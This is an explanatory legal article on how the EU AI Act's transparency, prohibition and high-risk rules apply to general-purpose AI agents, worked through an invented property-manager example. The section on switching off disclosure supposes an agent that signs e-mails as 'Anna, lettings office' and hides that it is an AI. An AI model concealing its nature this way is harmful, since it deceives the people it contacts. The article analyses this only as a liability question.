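# How general-purpose AI agents comply with the EU AI Act's rules on transparency and societal harm

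## What the AI Act asks of agents, and from when

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. The law covers companies and public bodies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and those in the EU that use such systems in their work. It also applies to businesses outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output.

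An AI agent is an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it, such as by sending an e-mail or calling another program. A general-purpose agent can do many kinds of task, from booking a flight to chasing an unpaid invoice. The Act does not define "agent" and has no chapter on agents. Anyone who builds or uses one has to work out the rules from two sets of provisions about AI in general.

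### Rules for systems and rules for models

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the rules for systems in 2021. The Council and the Parliament, which pass EU laws, then added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini.

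The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. High-risk uses come next and carry the Act's heaviest duties. They include software that sorts CVs for recruiters or scores loan applicants. The third level covers systems that may leave people unaware that they are talking to a machine or looking at something a machine made, and the Act requires transparency about this. It places almost no requirements on the remaining systems.

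The level depends mainly on how a system is meant to be used. The Act barely regulates software that ranks invoices by due date, but software that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, even if it runs on the same code. Article 3(12) defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text). The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. An agent sold to do whatever the office needs has no such narrow purpose, which causes much of the difficulty in applying the Act to agents.

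A system can be on more than one level of the pyramid. If a high-risk system also falls under Article 50, the transparency duties in that article apply in addition to the high-risk duties. Several transparency duties can also apply to one system. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, in *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), give the example of a system that generates images while it talks to someone. The provider may have to tell the person that they are dealing with AI and also put a machine-readable mark in the images. If the images are deep fakes, the business using the system may also have to label them.

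The rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the model is used for. Providers must keep technical documentation and pass information to the companies that build on their models, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into this class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision.

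### Model, system and agent

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built by other companies into many different products. An AI system is what people use. Article 3(1) describes it as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions "that can influence physical or virtual environments". A general-purpose AI system is one that is based on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes.

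*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's help site, the AI Act Service Desk, concludes that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of system and model are enough to cover them. The Commission notes that people use the term loosely but broadly agree that an agent must be able to receive and process input from its environment and carry out actions that may affect that environment. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model. It also usually has some form of interface, which is a component of a system, so the whole normally counts as an AI system. The Act's rules for models and its rules for systems therefore both apply.

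This seems right, because the legal definition of an AI system already includes autonomy and effects on the outside world, which is most of what people mean by an agent. The Article 50 guidelines also list AI agents, along with chatbots and image generators, as products whose providers have transparency duties.

But it only establishes that the Act applies. A provider still can't tell from it which level of risk an agent belongs to when customers can use the agent for thousands of purposes. The European Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is watching developments and may develop strategies for agents' risks if it sees a need. It has also invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

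According to the answer, a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive when the Commission decides whether to designate it as a model with systemic risk. A company may therefore face the stricter duties that come with designation partly because its model is good at powering agents.

### An example: the boiler repair

An invented case helps keep the provisions apart. A small software firm builds and sells an office agent based on another company's general-purpose model. One of its customers is a property manager with several blocks of flats. When a boiler breaks down in January, the manager tells the agent to get it repaired. The agent e-mails and phones tradespeople, negotiates the price, and pays the one who gets the job. It writes to the tenants about the days without hot water and posts an article about local heating rules on the manager's public website. Some weeks later,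 the manager asks the same agent to rank the applicants for a caretaker's job.

Under the Act, the company that made the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the property manager is a "deployer", which means someone who uses a system under their own authority and not just for private purposes. These roles can shift along a longer chain of suppliers. The tradespeople, tenants and applicants are outside persons, meaning that the agent contacts or affects them but they never gave it an instruction.

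Different steps of the errand fall under different provisions:

- The phone calls raise the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, in Article 50(1).
- The agent's synthetic voice and its written text raise the duty to mark output, in Article 50(2).
- The article on heating rules may need a visible notice under Article 50(4), unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.
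- Haggling is lawful in itself. It would come under the ban in Article 5(1)(a) only if the agent used manipulative or deceptive techniques to push someone into a decision that caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The payment raises no duty to disclose if the agent makes it through a bank's software. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of answers to common questions, places communication between machines outside Article 50(1).

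Ranking applicants for the caretaker's job differs from the boiler task because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The software is the same for both tasks, and only the instruction has changed.

### The duties and their dates

The table lists the duties that matter most for an agent like this one, and includes the high-risk rules to show when they apply. The dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For products already on sale, they come from Article 111 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces.

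| Provision | What it requires | Who owes it | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | No subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Anyone who markets, supplies or professionally uses the system | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5(1)(b) | No exploitation of vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where it distorts behaviour with the same kind of harm | Anyone who markets, supplies or professionally uses the system | 2 February 2025 |
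| Article 50(1) | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Provider of the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Mark generated audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect their origin | Provider of the system | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(4) | Label deep fakes, and label text that informs the public on matters of public interest unless the editorial exception applies | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
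| Article 55 | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk rules, listed uses such as recruitment (Annex III) | Additional safety and trustworthiness requirements | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
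| High-risk rules, regulated products (Annex I) | Additional safety and trustworthiness requirements | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, set the two high-risk dates. It was signed on 8 July 2026, according to its entry in EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Most of the AI Act began to apply less than a week after that.

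One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has requested and published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. Europe's standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's note, by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

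The software firm had until 2 December to make its agent mark its output if it first put the agent on the market in June 2026, but a agent launched in September had to do so from the start. The extra four months apply only to Article 50(2), so in both cases the firm had to tell people without delay that they were dealing with an agent. Deployers don't have to label content from before 2 August 2026 retroactively, though the European Commission encourages them to do so where they can.

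Applicant ranking has its own transitional rule. High-risk systems on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the new rules only if their design changes significantly after that date, with a separate deadline in 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. An agent may not benefit for long, since companies often rebuild such products.

A duty can also apply before anyone enforces it. The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, but their enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's timeline. Providers of the most capable models likewise had duties for a year before the Commission could use its powers against them. During that year the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, and it plans to keep using such talks as its first tool, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act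 obligations for providers*. The AI Office can now also demand information, require measures to reduce a risk, impose fines or have a model withdrawn.

### What weight the Commission's guidelines carry

Article 50 is short and leaves many practical questions open, such as when it is "obvious" that one is talking to a machine. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on such points. The guidelines on Article 50, known as the Transparency Guidelines, state that they are non-binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A firm therefore does not break the law merely by departing from them, and it could still lose in court after following them exactly.

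The Commission's guidelines carry weight in practice. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. Article 99(1) of the Act also requires member states to take the guidelines into account when they put their penalty rules into effect. Under Article 99, whether an infringement was intentional or negligent is relevant to the fine, and a software firm that had followed the guidelines would have a decent argument that its infringement was neither.

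Stephenson Harwood dates the guidelines' adoption to 20 July 2026, but on that day the Commission only approved the content of a draft. The Commission's covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), put off formal adoption until all the translations were ready and stated that the guidelines would apply only from then. The Commission's official download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted and has offered the English text with 22 translations since its last update on 5 November. They appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November as C/2026/6005, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), a notice from the University of Valencia's European documentation centre.

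So Article 50 was in force for about three months before its guidelines formally took effect. The delay made little difference to companies, because they could read the approved text from July and their duties come from the Act. The Service Desk's answer on agents is weaker support than the guidelines, because it is a help-page reply that the Commission marks as preliminary. Both texts can change, and Article 96(2) allows the Commission to update its guidelines on its own initiative or when member states ask.

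## Deciding who is responsible for an agent

The AI Act attaches its duties to roles, and one company can have different roles for different systems. The software firm in the boiler example is the provider of its office agent, but it is only a deployer of the AI bookkeeping tool that it bought from someone else. Six questions, asked about one agent at a time, settle most cases:

1. Is the product a model, a component or a complete AI system? Article 50 covers only systems.
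2. Who developed the system, or had it developed, and supplied it or put it into use under their own name? This is the provider, who owes disclosure and marking.
3. Who decides what to use the system for, and how? This is the deployer, who owes labelling.
4. Is the use purely private? Then the user has no duties as a deployer.
5. Does the system or its output reach the EU?
6. Has anyone since changed the system or its purpose? They may have become a provider.

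### Provider and deployer

A company can be a provider without writing any software. If a property management company pays a freelance programmer to write an agent and then runs it under its own name, the company has had the agent developed and is its provider. This is true whether or not anyone pays for the finished system.

The deployer test depends on "authority" over the system. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), discussed above, authority means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used, including its outputs. It does not require technical control. The property manager can't change the agent's code and may not know which plumbers the agent will call, but is still the deployer because it chose to hand repairs to the agent. If authority required step-by-step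 control, the most autonomous agents would have no deployer.

A clerk who types the instruction is not a separate deployer, and the manager is still the deployer if a freelancer runs the agent on the manager's behalf. By contrast, the European Commission says that a company is not a deployer if it hires an advertising agency and takes no part in deciding whether or how the agency uses AI. By the same logic, if the manager hires a maintenance company that uses its own agent to find plumbers, the maintenance company is the deployer.

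Businesses that only carry the agent's messages, such as the e-mail service or the website host, are not deployers. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act does not oblige them to. A broadcaster does not become a deployer by labelling someone else's deep fake.

### Private use and testing

A tenant who uses the same agent at home to complain to the manager about the cold is not a deployer, because the use is personal. The European Commission interprets this exclusion broadly, applying it even to someone who makes deep fakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. The exclusion does not apply when a person regularly earns money from the activity, so a retired teacher who lets out one flat and has an agent deal with its boiler would probably count as a professional user.

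The private-use exclusion removes only the deployer's duties. If someone puts a deep fake on a family Christmas card, the provider of the tool must still mark the picture. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, and neither the definition of a provider nor the private-use exclusion exempts hobbyists who write their own agents. On a literal reading, a hobbyist whose home-made agent e-mails strangers has the same disclosure and marking duties as a company.

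The Act does not apply to testing before a system is on the market or in service, but this exception does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The software firm can rely on the exception while its agent rings colleagues who pretend to be plumbers, but not once the agent rings real plumbers to see how they react.

### Firms outside the EU

The Act applies even to foreign companies that do not sell in the EU if people there use their systems' output, but the European Commission narrows this test for both providers and deployers. The Act should not apply to a foreign provider that has not marketed its system in the EU solely because of incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use there. A foreign deployer has labelling duties only if it foresees that the content will be spread and used in the EU, and posting a deep fake on the open internet meets this condition.

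These limits suit content better than agents, because an agent may choose whom to contact. Suppose a landlord in Ohio tells an agent sold only in the United States to find a discontinued valve, and it e-mails a dealer in Gdańsk. One such message may well be incidental. But a company that gives its agent open access to the web and e-mail would struggle to argue that these messages were unforeseeable, especially once it had hundreds of them in its logs.

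### Three ways to supply the same agent

If the model company also sells the agent, it is the provider of both the model and the system. It must meet the disclosure and marking duties for the agent as well as the separate duties for models, and it can build the transparency measures into the model. The property manager is the deployer and must do any required labelling, for instance of the article on heating rules. In this arrangement, the AI Office supervises the provider instead of the national authorities that would normally do so.

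If the small firm builds the agent on a bought model, the model and the agent are regulated separately and a different company is responsible for each, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains. The firm must meet the disclosure and marking requirements. The model company doesn't have to meet either, because Article 50 does not apply to models. The firm may use a marking tool that the model company supplies, but it must still be able to show that the marks meet the legal standard. *Chatbot rules under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the Dutch law firm Law & More, similarly says that a business that builds a chatbot on a third party's model and offers it under its own name will often be the provider.

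The firm might also train the bought model further on its own data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle when this creates a new model, and that the Commission has tried to do so in guidelines. The test is whether the modification used about a third as much computing power as the original training. Few small firms will come close to this. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a firm that met this test would have duties only for the modification itself, such as documenting the new data.

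If the property manager assembles the agent from open-source parts, it is both provider and deployer and owes all three duties. The people who published the parts owe none of them, as long as no part is itself an AI system. RTR, an Austrian regulator, has a similar arrangement. It runs a chatbot about the AI Act on its own server with two open-source models, one from Snowflake and one from Mistral, and classifies the result as an AI system that is in principle subject to the Act.

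An open-source licence does not exempt a complete agent from Article 50. If a developer publishes one that works as soon as someone installs it, the developer is the provider, and a manager who runs it unchanged is only a deployer. A toolkit that does nothing until the user connects a model and writes the instructions looks more like a component. Many projects fall between the two.

| Who supplies the agent | Disclosure | Marking | Labelling |
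|---|---|---|---|
| The model company | Model company | Model company | Property manager |
| The software firm, using a bought model | Software firm | Software firm | Property manager |
| The property manager, using open-source parts | Property manager | Property manager | Property manager |
| Either company, to a tenant for private use | The company that sells the agent | The company that sells the agent | Nobody |

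The property manager can't treat the provider's marking as its own labelling. Reed Smith, a law firm, points out that people must be able to perceive a label without special tools, and that deployers are expected to use contracts and interface settings to make sure the label reaches people.

### How a role changes

Under the current text of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

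For all other systems, only the general definition of a provider applies. The European Commission gives the example of a company that modifies an existing generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. That company is the provider of the new system, while the original provider remains responsible for the old one. It is less clear whether a reseller that only swaps the logo on the office agent is a provider. The reseller has not developed the agent itself, so the answer depends on whether buying an unbranded product counts as having it developed.

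The caretaker's job is an example of the third situation. A user who has the agent rank applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is a high-risk use. This can happen only if the agent was not already high-risk when the firm sold it, which depends on how the firm described it. From 2 December 2027, the new provider takes on all the duties in Article 16.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it, which uses a job description to turn a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist. The company becomes a provider because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it has not altered the underlying system. Schnurr finds two other cases unclear: HR staff who rank candidates by hand but have a general assistant summarise the CVs and compare the candidates'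 skills, and university teachers who have an assistant draft exam questions and sample answers but do the grading themselves. A low threshold for what counts as changing the purpose would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. Schnurr wrote for the think tank CERRE, whose series on the Act received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and a high threshold would suit businesses that use such assistants. But the worry about a low threshold is reasonable, given the obligations on providers of high-risk systems.

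The property manager's request is closer to the recruiting tool, because the agent itself produces the ranking. Yet the manager has built nothing, and one typed sentence seems a weak reason to impose a manufacturer's duties. Responsibility is even harder to assign if the manager only says "fill the caretaker's job by Friday" and the agent, on its own, replies to the five strongest applicants and ignores the rest, because nobody chose a high-risk purpose. Schnurr considers the rule poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks for guidance. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on responsibility along the supply chain.

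When the role of provider does pass to the user, the first provider must help. Under the AI Omnibus, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), this includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But the first provider does not have to help if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A careful software firm will put that in its terms, and the property manager could then have all the duties of a provider without any right to the documents needed to fulfil them. Read literally, the exception also cancels the sentence that releases the first provider from its role, though the surrounding wording suggests that lawmakers meant it to cancel only the duty to cooperate.

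### When the user switches off the disclosure

The property manager might tell the agent to sign its e-mails to plumbers "Anna, lettings office" and never to mention AI. If the agent does so, the software firm, as the provider, has probably infringed Article 50(1). The manager has not, because Article 50(1) binds only the provider.

The firm must design the agent so that people know they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission, people must be informed consistently throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people directly, it should build disclosure into the agent's architecture. A notice that any customer can remove with a one-sentence instruction doesn't seem to meet that standard. The firm's terms of service might forbid such instructions, which could help it recover its losses from the manager,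 but the plumbers still wouldn't know they were dealing with an AI.

Article 50(1) does not limit the provider's duty to inform people to interfaces the provider controls, though vendors may prefer that narrower view. botBrains, which sells agents to businesses, accepts that it is the provider and informs people wherever it controls the interface they see, such as a chat window. It controls no such interface when an agent writes from a customer's own mailbox.

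The answer may change if the manager has to work harder to remove the notice, for example by filtering it out of all outgoing mail. The Commission ties the provider's responsibility to the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider", and the firm did supply an agent that identified itself. The manager might then be the provider of a modified system. But adding a mail filter is very different from retraining a system, which is the Commission's example, and Article 25 doesn't apply because arranging repairs is not a high-risk use. A determined user could therefore leave the plumbers uninformed without anyone clearly breaching Article 50(1).

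Other laws may still apply to the manager. Article 50(6) preserves the transparency duties that deployers have under other EU and national laws. EU consumer law prohibits businesses from misleading consumers about the main characteristics of a service, which may protect the tenants. It would not protect the plumbers, because they are acting as businesses.

### Whether agent builders can meet their duties

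Dividing duties by role assumes that each company can carry out its own, which Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt in *Regulating AI Agents*. Model companies have most of the technical expertise, while agent builders and users know more about where an agent works. Agents widen this gap because some risks arise only once someone combines a model with particular tools and uses it in a particular setting. The model company can't foresee all of these risks, and the builder can't inspect the model's inner workings. Nannini and colleagues likewise report that legal scholars had already seen the Act's fixed roles as a poor fit for systems that delegate work and act through chains of tools.

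A builder's product can also change without the builder touching it. In a hospital example from Schnurr, one vendor updates a system that scores patients' risk before surgery. A second vendor's system uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds on the ward, so it may get worse at spotting patients in trouble even though nobody has altered it. Similarly, if the model company updates the office agent's model, the agent might start leaving out a notice that it gave reliably the week before, and the software firm would be responsible.

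The objection is fairly weak for disclosure, though. The firm can use ordinary code to add a fixed line about AI to every e-mail and a recorded one to every call, whatever the model does.

The objection is stronger for marking. Some marking techniques work inside the model as it generates text, and a firm that only rents access to a model usually can't add them. Gardhouse and colleagues think that some safeguards, such as preventing the model from generating prohibited content, work better in the model than in each separate agent. The European Commission encourages model companies to build in marking and other transparency measures that help the firms downstream, but this encouragement doesn't create a duty. For models with systemic risk only, the Commission adds that such measures may, where appropriate, form part of the provider's obligation to reduce risks.

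Article 53(1)(b), in the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, requires model companies to give firms that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The European Commission can enforce this duty with fines. The duty does not cover open-source models without systemic risk, so a property manager who builds an agent from such models has the most duties and the weakest claim to documentation. Documentation of a model also cannot describe how the model will behave with tools its maker has never seen.

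Contracts can settle some of the responsibilities the Act leaves open. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access. Suppliers that publish free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. The Act requires no agreement for an agent that only has to meet Article 50. Law & More sensibly advises businesses to settle in writing who does what, but a small firm buying access on a large model company's standard terms may have little chance to negotiate.

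## Classifying an agent that can do many things

The AI Act's requirement for a written agreement of this kind, like most of its heavier duties, depends on whether the agent is high-risk. The provider has to decide this before it sells the agent. It first checks that the product is an AI system and that Article 5 doesn't ban its intended purpose. Then it compares that purpose with the products and uses that Article 6 treats as high-risk. If the agent matches one, the provider may still qualify for the exception for minor tasks in Article 6(3).

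Article 50 applies however the agent is classified, so the software firm must give plumbers the required information even if its lawyers are still working out which category the agent is in.

The most detailed guidance on these steps is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission released the draft on 19 May, according to a law firm's review, DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The Commission took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have come out by early December. Neither the draft nor the Transparency Guidelines bind a court, but the draft is a weaker guide because the Commission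 can still change it, and parts of it need revision.

### AI systems and banned uses

An agent normally counts as an AI system, even when it does something like paying a plumber, which doesn't closely resemble the outputs listed in the definition, such as recommendations and decisions. Those outputs are only examples, and the payment carries out the agent's decision about who gets the job and at what price. It would also be odd if the Act covered software that recommends a plumber but not software that hires one.

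The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets the Act's definition of an AI system. Ordinary automation, such as a standing order that pays a window cleaner each month, falls outside the Act because it infers nothing from its input.

If a ban covers the use, the provider doesn't need to consider whether the system is high-risk, because no safeguard would make it lawful. For hiring, the European Commission draws attention to the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace. An agent that phoned the applicants for the caretaker's job and rated how nervous they sounded might well infringe this ban. An agent that judged the tone of their written applications probably wouldn't, because emotion recognition under the Act depends on biometric data, and the Commission doesn't count typed text as biometric data.

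### The high-risk categories

Article 6(1) covers products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and safety components of such products, if those laws require an outside body to assess them. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses and meets the legal definition of a medical device. An office agent will rarely fall into this category.

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing and the courts. An agent is high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes one of these uses. It isn't enough that people use it in one of the areas. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it.

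In the European Commission's view, human approval doesn't change what a system is for, so the agent stays in the same category even though the property manager reads its ranking of applicants and makes the final choice. The category also doesn't depend on whether any customer ever uses the system for the listed purpose, because the provider has to classify it before it reaches the market.

Besides recruitment, a property manager might unintentionally engage in other listed uses. Refusing the caretaker's request for leave is a decision about the terms of a working relationship, which Annex III also lists. Checking whether a prospective tenant can afford the rent resembles an assessment of creditworthiness. DLA Piper reports that the draft defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for services or meet credit obligations.

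Even the boiler repair is closer to being high-risk than it looks, because the employment area includes access to self-employment and many plumbers work for themselves. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system is an online platform that ranks self-employed service providers for consumers, because the ranking affects who gets work. But according to a footnote in the same draft, a system meant for comparing offers in a tender isn't high-risk merely because one of the offers could come from a sole trader, as long as it doesn't in effect select or exclude the person instead of the offer.

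By that test, an agent that picks the cheapest quote for Tuesday is comparing offers, while one that rejects a plumber because of bad reviews is judging a person. An agent told to find someone good at a fair price will do both. The Commission probably didn't have one landlord's choice of plumber in mind, since a platform's decisions affect a plumber's livelihood far more than one landlord's do. But it should set a threshold of scale, which it hasn't done.

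### The exception for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use escapes the high-risk category if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
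- It prepares the ground for an assessment.

The provider judges for itself whether its system meets the conditions. The European Commission wants them read narrowly, in light of the general requirement that the system must not materially influence the outcome.

The hiring examples in the draft show how narrow the difference can be between a high-risk system and one that is not. A system may confirm against an official register that an applicant holds a licence, book interviews, or send acknowledgements to applicants without being high-risk. It may also write a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications. If it works out the necessary qualifications itself from a rough description of the job, the European Commission regards it as high-risk. Given an ordinary office request such as "Write an advert for a caretaker", most agents would fill in the qualifications without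 asking.

The draft also partly settles a case that Schnurr found unclear, in which HR staff rank candidates by hand but have a general assistant summarise the CVs and compare skills. The draft treats sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory, but not assessing how well a candidate's experience fits the job description, because that can affect who reaches the next stage. A plain summary might therefore count as preparatory, but the comparison of skills probably wouldn't.

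The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Ranking applicants for a caretaker's job is almost always profiling, but grouping people by age or height may not be, because it need not involve any judgement about them. A system can also lose the exception by profiling people other than the applicants. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. It would normally meet the condition on past patterns, but it loses the exception because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

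A general-purpose agent has a more basic problem with the exception in Article 6(3), because the exception applies to systems and not to individual tasks. A firm that sells an interview scheduler can truthfully say that its product performs a narrow procedural task, but a firm whose agent schedules interviews and does many other tasks can't say that about the agent. The second firm could argue that interview scheduling is the only hiring task within the agent's intended purpose, but it must then have excluded all other hiring tasks from that purpose.

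Providers who rely on the exception must write down their reasoning before they sell the system, including why the system doesn't profile anyone. According to the European Commission's draft, which predates the adoption of the AI Omnibus, they must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine a provider who misclassifies a system to get around the high-risk rules.

### A purpose written before the task exists

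All of these steps depend on the intended purpose, which Article 3(12) takes from what the provider writes and says about the system. The idea comes from the EU's product-safety law, which also governs toys and pressure vessels. Nannini and colleagues trace much of the Act's vocabulary to this law. The maker of a pressure vessel knows what it is for, but the provider of an office agent writes its documentation months before a customer types in a task, and the agent then works out the steps for itself.

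The category can depend on who gives the agent a task, as well as on the task itself. The European Commission treats a system that recommends changes to a CV as outside the recruitment category if a job applicant uses it, because the employer doesn't control that use. An applicant could use the same office agent to improve the CV that the property manager's agent will later rank.

Before the draft came out, it was unclear how much a provider's description of its agent counted. Gardhouse and colleagues write that either a provider can avoid the high-risk category by describing its agent as meant for something else, or authorities may look past the description to how people use the agent. They warn that if the description is enough, agents with a large effect on people's lives could escape the Act's main obligations.

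Under paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission will treat a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its application or exclude those uses. This applies in particular where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Ruling them out in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or general presentation promote them. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent "across all materials".

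DLA Piper calls this a presumption and thinks it may set a high bar, because many providers of general-purpose systems openly advertise them for human resources or public-sector decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity" and read it as a default rule that a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant documents. The wording is slightly less strict than that, because a firm that consistently presents its agent as a tool for e-mail, invoices and repairs has limited the agent's application even if it never mentions hiring.

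The argument for paragraph 12 is that it holds providers to what they advertise. A firm that markets an agent for any office task has told its customers that they can use it for hiring, and it shouldn't be able to profit from that broad promise while excluding hiring in the small print.

But paragraph 12 of the draft is hard to reconcile with the Act, because it relies on foreseeability to bring uses inside an agent's intended purpose. The Act uses foreseeability to define "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the European Commission itself describes, two paragraphs earlier in the draft, as by definition outside the intended purpose. The best defence of paragraph 12 is that it uses foreseeability only to interpret a vague promise. If a provider says its agent can do "any task", the tasks the agent can plainly do are a sensible guide to what the provider meant. On that view, foreseeability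 could never make an agent high-risk if the provider had described it precisely.

Another objection comes from Article 25, which refers to general-purpose AI systems that have not been classified as high-risk but become high-risk when someone changes their purpose. Lawmakers evidently expected such systems to exist. Paragraph 12 allows for them only where providers have set clear limits. The footnote on tenders is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 12, because in it the European Commission declines to classify a system by its theoretical capabilities.

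### The caretaker's job under four readings

The property manager asks the office agent to rank job applicants, although the agent wasn't sold for hiring. Ranking them is clearly a high-risk use. The draft's high-risk examples include a tool that gives recruiters a "top 5 candidates" list they can override, and the exception doesn't apply because the agent profiles people. The dispute is about when the agent became high-risk and who is responsible for it.

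The table shows the result for three versions of the software firm's marketing. In the first, the firm sells the agent for "whatever the office needs". In the second, it sells the agent for e-mail, invoices and repairs, and rules out hiring in every document. In the third, it rules out hiring in its terms of service but shows the agent sorting job applications in a sales video.

| When is the agent high-risk? | "Whatever the office needs" | Hiring ruled out everywhere | Ruled out in the terms, shown in the video |
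|---|---|---|---|
| By default, unless the provider clearly limits it (European Commission, Gardhouse and colleagues) | From the day of sale; the firm is responsible | Not at sale; the manager may become the provider | From the day of sale; the firm is responsible |
| When high-risk use is foreseeable (Nannini and colleagues) | The firm is exposed | The firm is safer if it also blocks hiring technically | The firm is exposed |
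| Only when someone uses it that way (DLA Piper's starting point) | Not at sale; the manager may become the provider | Not at sale; the manager may become the provider | Not at sale; the manager may become the provider |
| Only when the provider markets it that way (a literal reading of Article 3(12)) | Not at sale; the manager may become the provider | Not at sale; the manager may become the provider | From the day of sale; the firm is responsible |

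Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use intended "by the provider". DLA Piper starts from a different view, that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it. This matches how people work with agents, but it is hard to square with Article 25, which makes users providers when they depart from the intended purpose. That rule would be unnecessary if users defined the purpose from the start. DLA Piper acknowledges that Article 3(12) complicates its view.

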